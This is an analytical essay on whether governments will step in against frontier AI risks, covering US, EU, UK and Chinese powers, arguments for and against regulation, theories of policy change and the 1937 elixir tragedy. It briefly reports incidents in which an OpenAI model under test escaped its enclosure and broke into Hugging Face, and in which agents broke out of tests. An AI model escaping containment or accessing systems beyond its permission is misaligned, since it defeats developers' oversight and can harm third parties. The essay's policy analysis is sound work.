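# Can governments be relied on to step in against the risks of frontier AI? The evidence from AI regulation so far

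## What it would mean for a government to step in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others make these models. Much of the thinking about AI risk depends on the prediction that national governments will intervene in frontier AI development when necessary. Intervention, or stepping in, is any government act that changes what a frontier developer may or must do, from compelling a company to disclose information to halting the training of a model.

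In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) defended a strong version of the prediction. Writing shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, he criticized "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise in many stories about AI that society overlooks the danger. Barnett expected broad safety regulation to arrive by default and to grow stricter as models became more capable. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His essay contrasts this view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued in 2017 that there is no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everybody knows that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for acting.

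Whether governments will step in affects how strong companies' own safeguards need to be. Someone who expects governments to impose strong safeguards once models become dangerous can accept weaker ones from companies in the meantime, on the view that the state will require the rest and bind competitors too. Without that expectation, there are only the companies' own safeguards to rely on.

Anthropic is an example of a company that expected governments to step in. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had never expected to manage the hardest safeguards alone. It had hoped that by the time models needed them, the danger would be plain and governments would help. Government action had instead "moved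 slowly", and the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless from what it thought the whole industry should do. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which has an interest in how its retreat is explained. It also complicates the argument above that companies should do more when governments are slow. Anthropic concluded that a company acting alone cannot put some safeguards in place, so it promised less when governments did not help.

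### The risks at issue

Four dangers recur in the debate. The first is misuse for cyberattack. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws. The second is misuse for biological attack, a concern that led OpenAI to restrict access to its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an incident in July in which an OpenAI model under test escaped its enclosure and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The fourth is that AI may speed up its own development. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be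 Bound by It* (2026) notes that AI companies already describe their systems as heavily involved in AI research. Models can do that work inside a company without going on sale, which is a problem for laws that regulate products on a market.

### Who can act, and by what route

In the United States, the strongest way for the government to step in is for Congress to pass a statute. A statute binds companies, courts enforce it, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills were in circulation and that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points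 out that from January one party will control Congress and the other the White House.

A president can move faster by executive order, which instructs federal agencies to use powers they already have, but the next president can cancel it just as fast. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order early in his second term, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026). On 2 June 2026 he signed one of his own. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

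Agencies also act on their own authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. But according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers under the June order. The Commerce Department can also issue an export-control directive, which restricts the transfer of a technology to foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States. States pass their own laws, which Congress could override with a federal rule on the same matter. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and AP found members of Congress still divided over whether to do it.

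The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models, the legal category that covers frontier models, and its AI Office supervises them. Companies with the most capable models have extra duties for "systemic risk". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

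The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that evaluates frontier models but has no power to block them. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation. In China, the 2023 Interim Measures of the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. That assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot tells the public, so a model could do well on it and still help someone build a weapon.

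A voluntary commitment is weaker than any of these instruments because it is only a company's public promise to a government, and no law enforces it. Lawfare gives the standard example, from July 2023, when the Biden administration had the leaders of seven AI companies promise a set of safety practices. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* objects that a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound."

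### Six degrees of intervention

The mildest form of intervention is the information request, a formal demand that a company answer questions or hand over documents. The EU first used this power in late August 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and the company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

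Compulsory disclosure is a standing duty to publish or file information without waiting for a request. The EU imposes one, as does California through SB 53, and New York will when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic describes all three as requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Disclosure alone does not establish whether a framework is any good.

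An audit is a check by someone outside the company. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, singles out an Illinois act for requiring annual third-party audits. No US federal law requires them. The AI Office has a related power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, is common but rarely compulsory. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported in May that developers were already giving American and British agencies early access to models. Trump's June order asks for up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Mondaq, the order does not require anyone to submit a model, and it expressly does not authorise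 licences or permits for new ones. In mid-October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the resulting framework.

Europe comes closer to compulsion, though how close is in dispute. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to demand access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reads this as a power to evaluate models before release. Against this reading, the Huxiu analysis notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Andrš thinks the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. The question now matters in practice, because *EU’s AI rules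 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of tests. Until the question is settled, the safest statement is that no Western government has a clear legal right to test every frontier model before its release.

Governments in at least three places can block a release, though lawmakers in none of them designed that power as a general veto over dangerous models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It can also accept a company's offer to reduce a risk and make that offer binding. These powers cover only the EU market, so a company could comply and still sell the model elsewhere. China can use its registration rule to keep a service from the public. The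 United States has no blocking statute, but in June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models and forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress concludes that the American scheme is "voluntary" in name only and amounts to de facto licensing. That seems right about the pressure on companies but overstates their legal obligations, because a company that refuses to take part breaks no rule.

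No government has an express power to halt the training of a frontier model. China's government could probably do so by instructing a domestic company, without a specific law. In the United States, the power exists only in bills, which Crowell & Moring summarise. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore act before any harm occurred, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would apparently have to wait until it had. California has also published recommendations that include emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that such proposals don't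 specify what evidence would justify the order.

### Five tests of a response

A government can act on AI without reducing the danger. Five questions help distinguish between kinds of response.

- Was it in time? The response has to take effect before the harm it is supposed to prevent.
- Was it binding? A company that disagrees must still have to comply.
- Could the state carry it out? Officials need staff, access and technical skill. When the AI Office's powers began, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
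- Did it address the risk in question? The trigger in Trump's June order is a benchmark of cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not set it off.
- Did it last? A rule that disappears with the next election protects nobody afterwards.

Suppose a developer warns its government in March that a model due out in June can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. In April the prime minister issues a decree that bans the sale of the model until the company files a biosecurity report, with a ruinous fine for violations. Nobody at the ministry can check the report, so officials take the company's word for it. The decree covers only sales, and the company had always planned to release the model as a free download. A year later a new prime minister repeals the decree. In the ordinary sense, this government stepped in, but it passed only two of the five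 tests, because its decree was in time and binding. A careful statute three years later might pass the other four tests, but it would come too late to help against a model that anyone could download in June.

The tests are not always equally important. A halt of a few weeks can be enough if the developer can fix the fault in that time, and a voluntary promise works as long as every relevant company keeps it.

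### Three questions that people run together

"Will governments step in?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. The easiest version is whether governments will act at all. Some already have, as the powers described above show. Many people who worried about AI saw this as the boldest part of Barnett's prediction, and it has held up well.

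Whether governments will act in time is a harder question. People who expect them to often count on a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could move governments to act. Such an event may open a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. For this to work, the warning must come early enough and somebody must have drafted the law beforehand. Anthropic's complaint of February 2026 was about timing, and the company named three sets of rules that governments had made.

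Barnett also worried about whether governments would act well. He was less concerned that politicians would ignore AI than that they would rush into rules based on a poor understanding of the risk. His example was the 1998 US copyright law, which passed with strong support from both parties and made it a crime to bypass digital locks even when no copying followed. Some critics blame the law for discouraging cryptography research around the world. Someone could therefore expect a great deal of AI regulation and still think that governments cannot be relied on.

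## The arguments: should governments act, and will they?

Whether governments should step in and whether they will are separate questions. Yudkowsky, for example, wants an international ban on building smarter-than-human AI and is pessimistic about getting one. They are connected, though, because an official convinced by the case against intervention will be slower to intervene.

### The case for state action

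The simplest argument for intervention is that frontier AI can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) sorts products by whom they endanger. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. He thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could kill people on the other side of the planet from the customer, and so requires treaties.

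When an attacker uses a model to break into a bank, the bank's customers lose money, and they had no say in how carefully the developer tested the model. Economists call such costs externalities, and a company that doesn't pay them will spend too little on preventing them.

The best reply is that developers bear a good part of the losses themselves. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on governing AI under uncertainty, grants that companies have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, which would damage their reputations and invite a regulatory backlash. But those incentives work only for failures that people can trace to a company, and only up to the largest loss the company can survive. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer, the developer has no further financial reason to prevent one ten times as large.

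Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that delays a model for six months of extra testing loses sales to its rivals, and the delay doesn't prevent the danger if they release something similar. Yudkowsky thinks individuals can't stop development either. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire and replace him, and if Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. Under a law that binds every developer, a company would not lose sales to rivals by being cautious.

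Opponents can answer that companies do sometimes hold back on their own, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from general release, and that a law covers only the territory of the government that passes it. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, take this limit as a reason for Congress to act instead of the states, since AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Yudkowsky takes it as a reason for a treaty. Neither conclusion helps a government that can only legislate at home, although a country where most frontier developers are based can do a lot on its own.

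Developers also ask for rules. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. A company that asks for limits on itself seems to argue against its own interest, and it knows its models better than anyone else does.

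A company that asks for regulation may be serving its own interest, because a company with a large safety staff can meet a testing requirement more cheaply than a newcomer can. Anton Leicht, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), recalled that opponents of evaluation requirements had called them regulatory capture because they matched what the leading developers wanted. Leicht is a policy researcher who broadly accepts the risks and has criticised the tactics of people trying to reduce them.

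The request carries more weight when people who don't sell models make it too. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on 13 July called "We Must Act Now" (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). The signatories ask governments and industry to build guardrails and institutions, though the statement is mainly about jobs and living standards. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This support suggests that the demand for rules isn't simply a strategy of the leading companies, though it doesn't show whether the rules would work.

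### The case against

Critics of intervention often begin by arguing that officials know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and that models change faster than laws. If a legislature writes today's test into law, it may be requiring the wrong test two years later.

A common answer is to delegate. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, an April 2026 op-ed in Colorado Politics, concedes that Congress will not write technical requirements fast enough. It proposes that Congress set lasting principles and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop testing methods. Governments can also hire experts. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, UK AISI published the results of its cyber tests of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to business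 leaders about the danger. That answers the charge of ignorance for only one institute and one kind of risk. Ministers might still not know how to respond to a worse result, and UK AISI could run the tests only because Anthropic cooperated.

Others fear that rules would entrench the companies already in the lead. Compliance has fixed costs, so a team of fifty lawyers and testers that is a small expense for Google might be most of a start-up's payroll. Legislators can respond by exempting developers below a certain size. This works better for frontier AI than in most industries, because training a frontier model is so expensive that most of the companies covered are already very large. Critics doubt that such exemptions will last, and concessions have not persuaded them so far. Leicht noted that academics who favour open-source AI and smaller companies largely kept up their opposition to SB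 1047, a Californian safety bill that failed in 2024, even after its sponsors made substantial changes.

The most influential argument against regulation in Washington is that it could weaken America's lead over China. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* attributes the White House's reluctance to regulate to its wish to keep that lead, and cites a warning from David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, that any regulations could hinder American firms. The strongest version of the argument is also about safety. It holds that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most dangerous models will eventually come from Chinese companies, which American law cannot reach.

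One reply is that the United States could lose some of its lead and still be ahead. A Slovenian op-ed, Delo's *Vlade naj UI urejajo, ne pa si jo lastijo* ("Governments should regulate AI, not own it"), points out that American companies still develop the great majority of the most advanced models. That is a fair point about the present, but a count of models doesn't measure how quickly Chinese developers catch up. A better reply is that the argument applies only to some rules. A year's halt could erase the lead, while a month of testing probably would not. Some rules would protect it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from American companies. He wants Congress to make the companies fix this before they train more powerful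 models.

Some opponents think existing law is enough. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, victims can sue negligent companies, and specialised agencies already regulate hospitals, banks and aircraft. On this view, governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. The Colorado Politics op-ed takes this position because AI will affect medicine and transport differently, but it makes an exception for the most advanced models, calling for stronger expectations about their testing and security.

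The exception seems hard to avoid. Criminal and liability law mostly apply after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. Delo's writer notes that governments acted on the ozone layer and on genetically modified organisms without waiting for complete scientific certainty. And a law about uses wouldn't apply if a model escaped its developer's control during a test, before any customer had used it.

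The last objection is that state control concentrates power. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticises a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information before deploying a frontier model. According to the article, the department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain "adverse scenarios" likely enough, and fewer people would then want to advance the frontier.

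Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more moderate case in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks a licensing body could not cover all the risks and would face political pressure from both the industry and its enemies. But he also thinks Mythos showed that laissez-faire is unlikely to work, and he would have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

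The best reply to this objection is that a government can be powerful without an AI statute, as the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic showed. A statute with clear thresholds and a right of appeal to a judge might restrain officials more than having no statute does. Government ownership is a separate problem, because a government that owns shares in a developer loses money when it blocks that developer's model. According to Delo's writer, Trump suggested in June that the federal government take stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly offered it a 5% stake a few weeks later.

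Most of these objections are strong against licensing, nationalisation or a long halt, and fairly weak against disclosure and outside testing. That leaves a good case for some intervention, but it doesn't mean governments will intervene.

### Why governments might act

Barnett's 2023 essay started from how people imagined the future. In a scenario sketched by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected in a comment that everybody understands oil spills, and that people would be more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett agreed and argued more generally that people's lack of concern about AI while its effects are small is a poor guide to how much they will care once those effects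 are large.

Barnett next argued that if governments had responded so much to weak AI systems, they would respond more to strong ones. By late 2023 Britain had held a summit on AI safety, Congress had held hearings, scientists had signed a warning about extinction, and Biden had issued his order, even though AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett also thought that progress in language models had caused this response more than any campaign had, which matters because progress would continue even if the campaigning stopped.

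The argument also depends on the danger being visible. Yudkowsky once pictured a small team in a basement whose program improves itself so quickly that the world has only weeks or hours to respond. In that case nobody would regulate in time, because nobody outside the team would know. Barnett thought it far more likely that capabilities would grow noticeably over years, in systems that companies deploy on a large scale. Researchers would then have time to demonstrate how models fail, and officials would listen.

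Each step is reasonable, but two have weaknesses. Visibility is weakest where companies use models internally to speed up AI research, because the public sees only what the companies disclose. And political interest didn't simply rise with capability after 2023. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025, where US Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Models had improved a great deal in between. Whittlestone mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons for the change.

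Interest then came back. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls someone from national security telling him that "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, thought this was fundamentally true. These events fit a weaker version of Barnett's argument, in which attention comes in bursts when officials see a capability they understand, and an election can undo it. The section on forecasts checks his specific predictions. Barnett has since moved further from those who fear AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 essay published by the AI company Mechanize, he, Erdil and Besiroglu answered critics who claim that their work will destroy the world.

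Even without public concern, there is reason to expect intervention, because states do not willingly leave strategic power in private hands. An intelligence agency would like to own a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws, and would not want a rival to have it. Ball says such models are both weapons and ordinary software. This motive produced the most forceful act so far, the order against foreign access to Anthropic's models. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, calls it the first time a government has forced the withdrawal of a publicly released frontier model.

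However, a government that wants control over a model doesn't necessarily want the model to be safe. GZERO reports that the administration had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which many people saw as retribution for the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. In that dispute, the state's security interest conflicted with a developer's limits on how its models could be used. The same interest would make a government reluctant to halt its own companies. Security interest is therefore good evidence that states will act on AI, but weaker evidence that they will act against loss of control.

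### Why they might not, or not in time

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky, his co-author, think officials have mostly failed to grasp the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, published in August 2025 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what they heard in Washington. Policymakers often thought the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the industry regularly said that regulation would fix the problem. Their worst example was Google's chief executive, who thought the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. An adviser told Soares and Yudkowsky that most members of Congress did not believe the companies when they said they were trying to build superintelligence.

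If this is right, confidence in Barnett's prediction can help make it false, because each side that expects the other to act has less reason to act itself.

Their evidence comes from their own meetings, and they are campaigners. A review in Lawfare judged the book's thesis unproven, because the risk of extinction depends on open questions. But officials and companies could each be waiting for the other even if the danger were only a very bad cyberattack. A bigger problem is that the evidence predates Mythos. Yudkowsky sounded more hopeful in April 2026. He had told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he admitted that some politicians were more sensible than he had expected. The pessimistic view still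 has support. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, found in September that governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

Optimists often answer that a shock will change this. Leicht attacked the idea in early 2025 in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, drawing a comparison with France in the 1930s. France responded to German rearmament by hurrying work on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that the German army later went around.

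Leicht's first worry is that no useful shock will come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing models, the small attacks that might have served as a warning never happen, and the first successful attacker is someone with the skill and money to do great damage. Near-misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may come so gradually that no single month is alarming.

He also thinks people might not recognize AI's role in a shock when it comes. A power grid that fails after an AI-assisted cyberattack looks much like one that fails after an ordinary attack. Investigators might find the model's role only months later, after politicians have responded by tightening the security of power companies. Pathogens spread faster than information about where they came from, and Leicht points to how long it took people to seriously discuss a possible laboratory origin of Covid.

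Even a shock that everyone attributes to AI could draw attention to the wrong risk. A deepfake that causes a stock market panic might make AI a national issue and lead to a law on deepfakes. Leicht expects the first such event to matter most, because afterwards parties will have taken positions and laws will be in place. He advises getting better at quickly tracing harm to AI, and building alliances with groups, such as unions, that a different kind of shock would make prominent.

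Mythos is partial evidence against Leicht's argument. It showed what a model could do before anyone had used it to cause a catastrophe. This was close to a near-miss, and it still changed the debate in Washington. But the cyber-only trigger in Trump's June order is the kind of narrow response Leicht warned about.

### Interests, timing and rivals

The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason to expect weak regulation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group shares a benefit, each member gets it whether or not they contribute, so most don't. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises much more easily. A safety law might be worth a little to each of 300 million people and cost five companies billions. The companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly any of the 300 million people will write to their representatives. The section on industry money gives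 the figures.

It may be especially hard to mobilize the public over AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political action. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to raise the subject. The messages were about jobs and income, so a warning about a catastrophe might have a different effect.

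Countries have passed clean-air laws that their polluters fought, so Olson's logic doesn't explain every case. In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson attributed such laws to "entrepreneurs", politicians and campaigners who draw public attention to a diffuse harm, usually with the help of a scandal or a crisis. AI developers' interests are also less uniform than a simple application of Olson suggests, since Anthropic has asked for rules that other developers might oppose. Olson's argument is still a reason to look for industry influence in the details of bills and in enforcement budgets, after the public has stopped watching.

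Timing is a problem even for a government that nobody lobbies. David Collingridge described why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and their customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2020, a government could have imposed almost any rule on large language models but would have had little idea which to choose. By 2030, hospitals and banks may depend on these models, which would make them harder to restrict.

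Leicht's 2024 essay describes the drawbacks of acting early. Advocates who wanted rules before the danger arrived had to describe it vividly, and some officials came to believe that AI-assisted pandemics were more imminent than they were. When later evidence showed that the models of the time posed limited biological risk, the advocates lost credibility. The rules also imposed paperwork immediately, while their benefit would be disasters avoided years later.

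Collingridge himself recommended choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to watch for errors. Leicht similarly advised building expert government bodies such as the AI safety institutes first, because they meet less opposition and can advise on binding rules when the risks are clearer. He conceded that this argument is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. *Radical Optionality* argues that uncertainty tempts governments to delay, and that delay has its own risks.

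Rivalry between states can stop even a government that understands the danger and wants to act. It faces the same problem as a cautious company, and no higher authority can bind its competitors. In *The political economy of AI*, an interview with Pethokoukis (2025), Leicht observed that fear of an opponent gaining technological superiority has often led to conflict.

Countries in a race can still reach an agreement. Yudkowsky gives the example of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on many points because neither side's leaders expected to do well out of a nuclear war. By the same reasoning, an agreement on AI would require both governments to fear the technology more than they fear each other, and a government that mostly hopes to win the race does not.

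### How an event becomes a law

Much of this disagreement is about what happens after something goes wrong, which political scientists have studied for decades. In the late 1970s, John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in American health and transport policy to find out why ideas that had made no progress for years suddenly became law. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to see as needing action because of statistics, complaints or a crisis. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and revise long before anyone in power wants them. The political stream contains elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

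A crisis or a change of government can open a policy window, but someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect a proposal to the problem and find the votes. The window closes when the public loses interest, the sympathetic minister changes jobs, or politicians pass something and consider the matter settled.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how that last outcome could happen in Congress. If a bill on chatbots and children passes, members could claim they had acted while leaving cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and extinction risk in partisan gridlock. According to an April article in Reason, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, was the AI bill most likely to become law.

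In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that Congress's response depended heavily on whether an organised group of experts was ready, as well as on the damage. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists brought Congress proposals for reducing damage from the next one. No comparable group pushed for measures to reduce hurricane damage in the years he studied, and politicians concentrated on relief.

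AI incidents may meet only part of Birkland's definition. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, everyone would know about the damage at once but might not learn that AI was involved until much later. When a model escapes from a test, its developer knows immediately that AI was the cause, but there may be no victims for a politician to name. An event with visible victims and an obvious AI cause would be the most likely to produce a law, but it might also be a disaster that the law should have prevented.

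In the United States, a bill must then get through Congress and past the president. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, which he expects to be hard at today's level of concern unless Congress weakens the bill until it is not especially useful. Londono (2026) welcomes the same obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, because only light-touch rules are likely to survive it.

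Preparation is the one factor that people can improve in advance. Whittlestone recommends drafting rules that no parliament would pass today, so that they are ready when interest returns. Similarly, Lawfare argues that if the government does not build up its technical staff and its methods for testing models, the next jump in capability might leave it with only one option, either to crack down or to accept the model. Leicht expects the next window fairly soon. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a conversation with Schneider, he predicted that politicians would wait out the 2026 midterm elections and enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something. But he expects AI politics to be "about politics, not AI", as the subtitle of his April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience* puts it, and he doubts that rising attention will produce the policy that AI experts want.

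### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts for the kinds of evidence in the following sections. Few of these writers made predictions this specific, so many entries extend their reasoning. Nearly all the accounts allow for some laws, so a new law alone does little to show which is right. Stronger evidence would be whether laws become stricter or weaker after the first attention fades, and whether a government ever restrains a developer at home when no foreign rival is involved.

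| Account | Laws | Enforcement | Voluntary commitments | Crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett: concern grows with capability | Broad, and stricter as models improve | Grows with the rules | An early stage that law replaces | Speed up an existing trend |
| Security motive | Controls on access and theft, few limits on development | Fast, often without a new statute | Companies comply under pressure | The state takes control of access |
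| Soares and Yudkowsky: each side relies on the other | Too weak without a treaty | Light, because officials trust companies | Do not stop the race | Officials misread the warning |
| Leicht: wake-up calls are unreliable | Narrow, about whichever harm made news | Depends on expertise built beforehand | No clear prediction | Often missed, or about the wrong harm |
| Olson: concentrated interests win | Delayed or weakened in the details | Short of money and staff | Industry prefers them to law | Help the public side briefly |
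| Collingridge: too early, then too late | Vague early, costly later | Hard once customers depend on the models | Fill the gap while harm is unclear | Come after the technology is entrenched |
| Races between states | Governments wait for their rivals | Lenient towards domestic companies | Weaken when a rival catches up | Lead to agreement only if rivals share the fear |
| Kingdon and Birkland: windows | Come in bursts, when a draft is ready | Fades with attention | A substitute when votes are lacking | Produce law if the cause is clear and advocates are organised |

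## What other dangerous technologies suggest

Governments have faced dangerous new technologies many times before AI, and optimists and pessimists both cite those cases. The cases show how long governments took to get from a first warning to a binding rule, and how much harm people suffered in between.

### Two drug laws

In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a law to replace the obsolete one of 1906. The FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History* describes the "five-year legislative battle" that followed. Congress held hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935 (listed in Carpenter and Sin, 2007, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*), but none led to a law. A company could still sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous.

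*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how, in 1937, the chief chemist of a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Shipments began in early September, and by the FDA's count 107 people died, many of them children. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles. They could legally seize them only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and the sale would have been lawful if the label had said "solution".

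President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about nine months after the first shipments of the elixir. Almost everything in the case favoured a law, including an existing agency, a pending bill and victims whom everybody could pity. But Ballentine quotes the FDA's commissioner complaining that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years, and those victims had not been enough to get the bill through Congress. The elixir, by contrast, killed its victims within weeks, and all the deaths came from one company's product.

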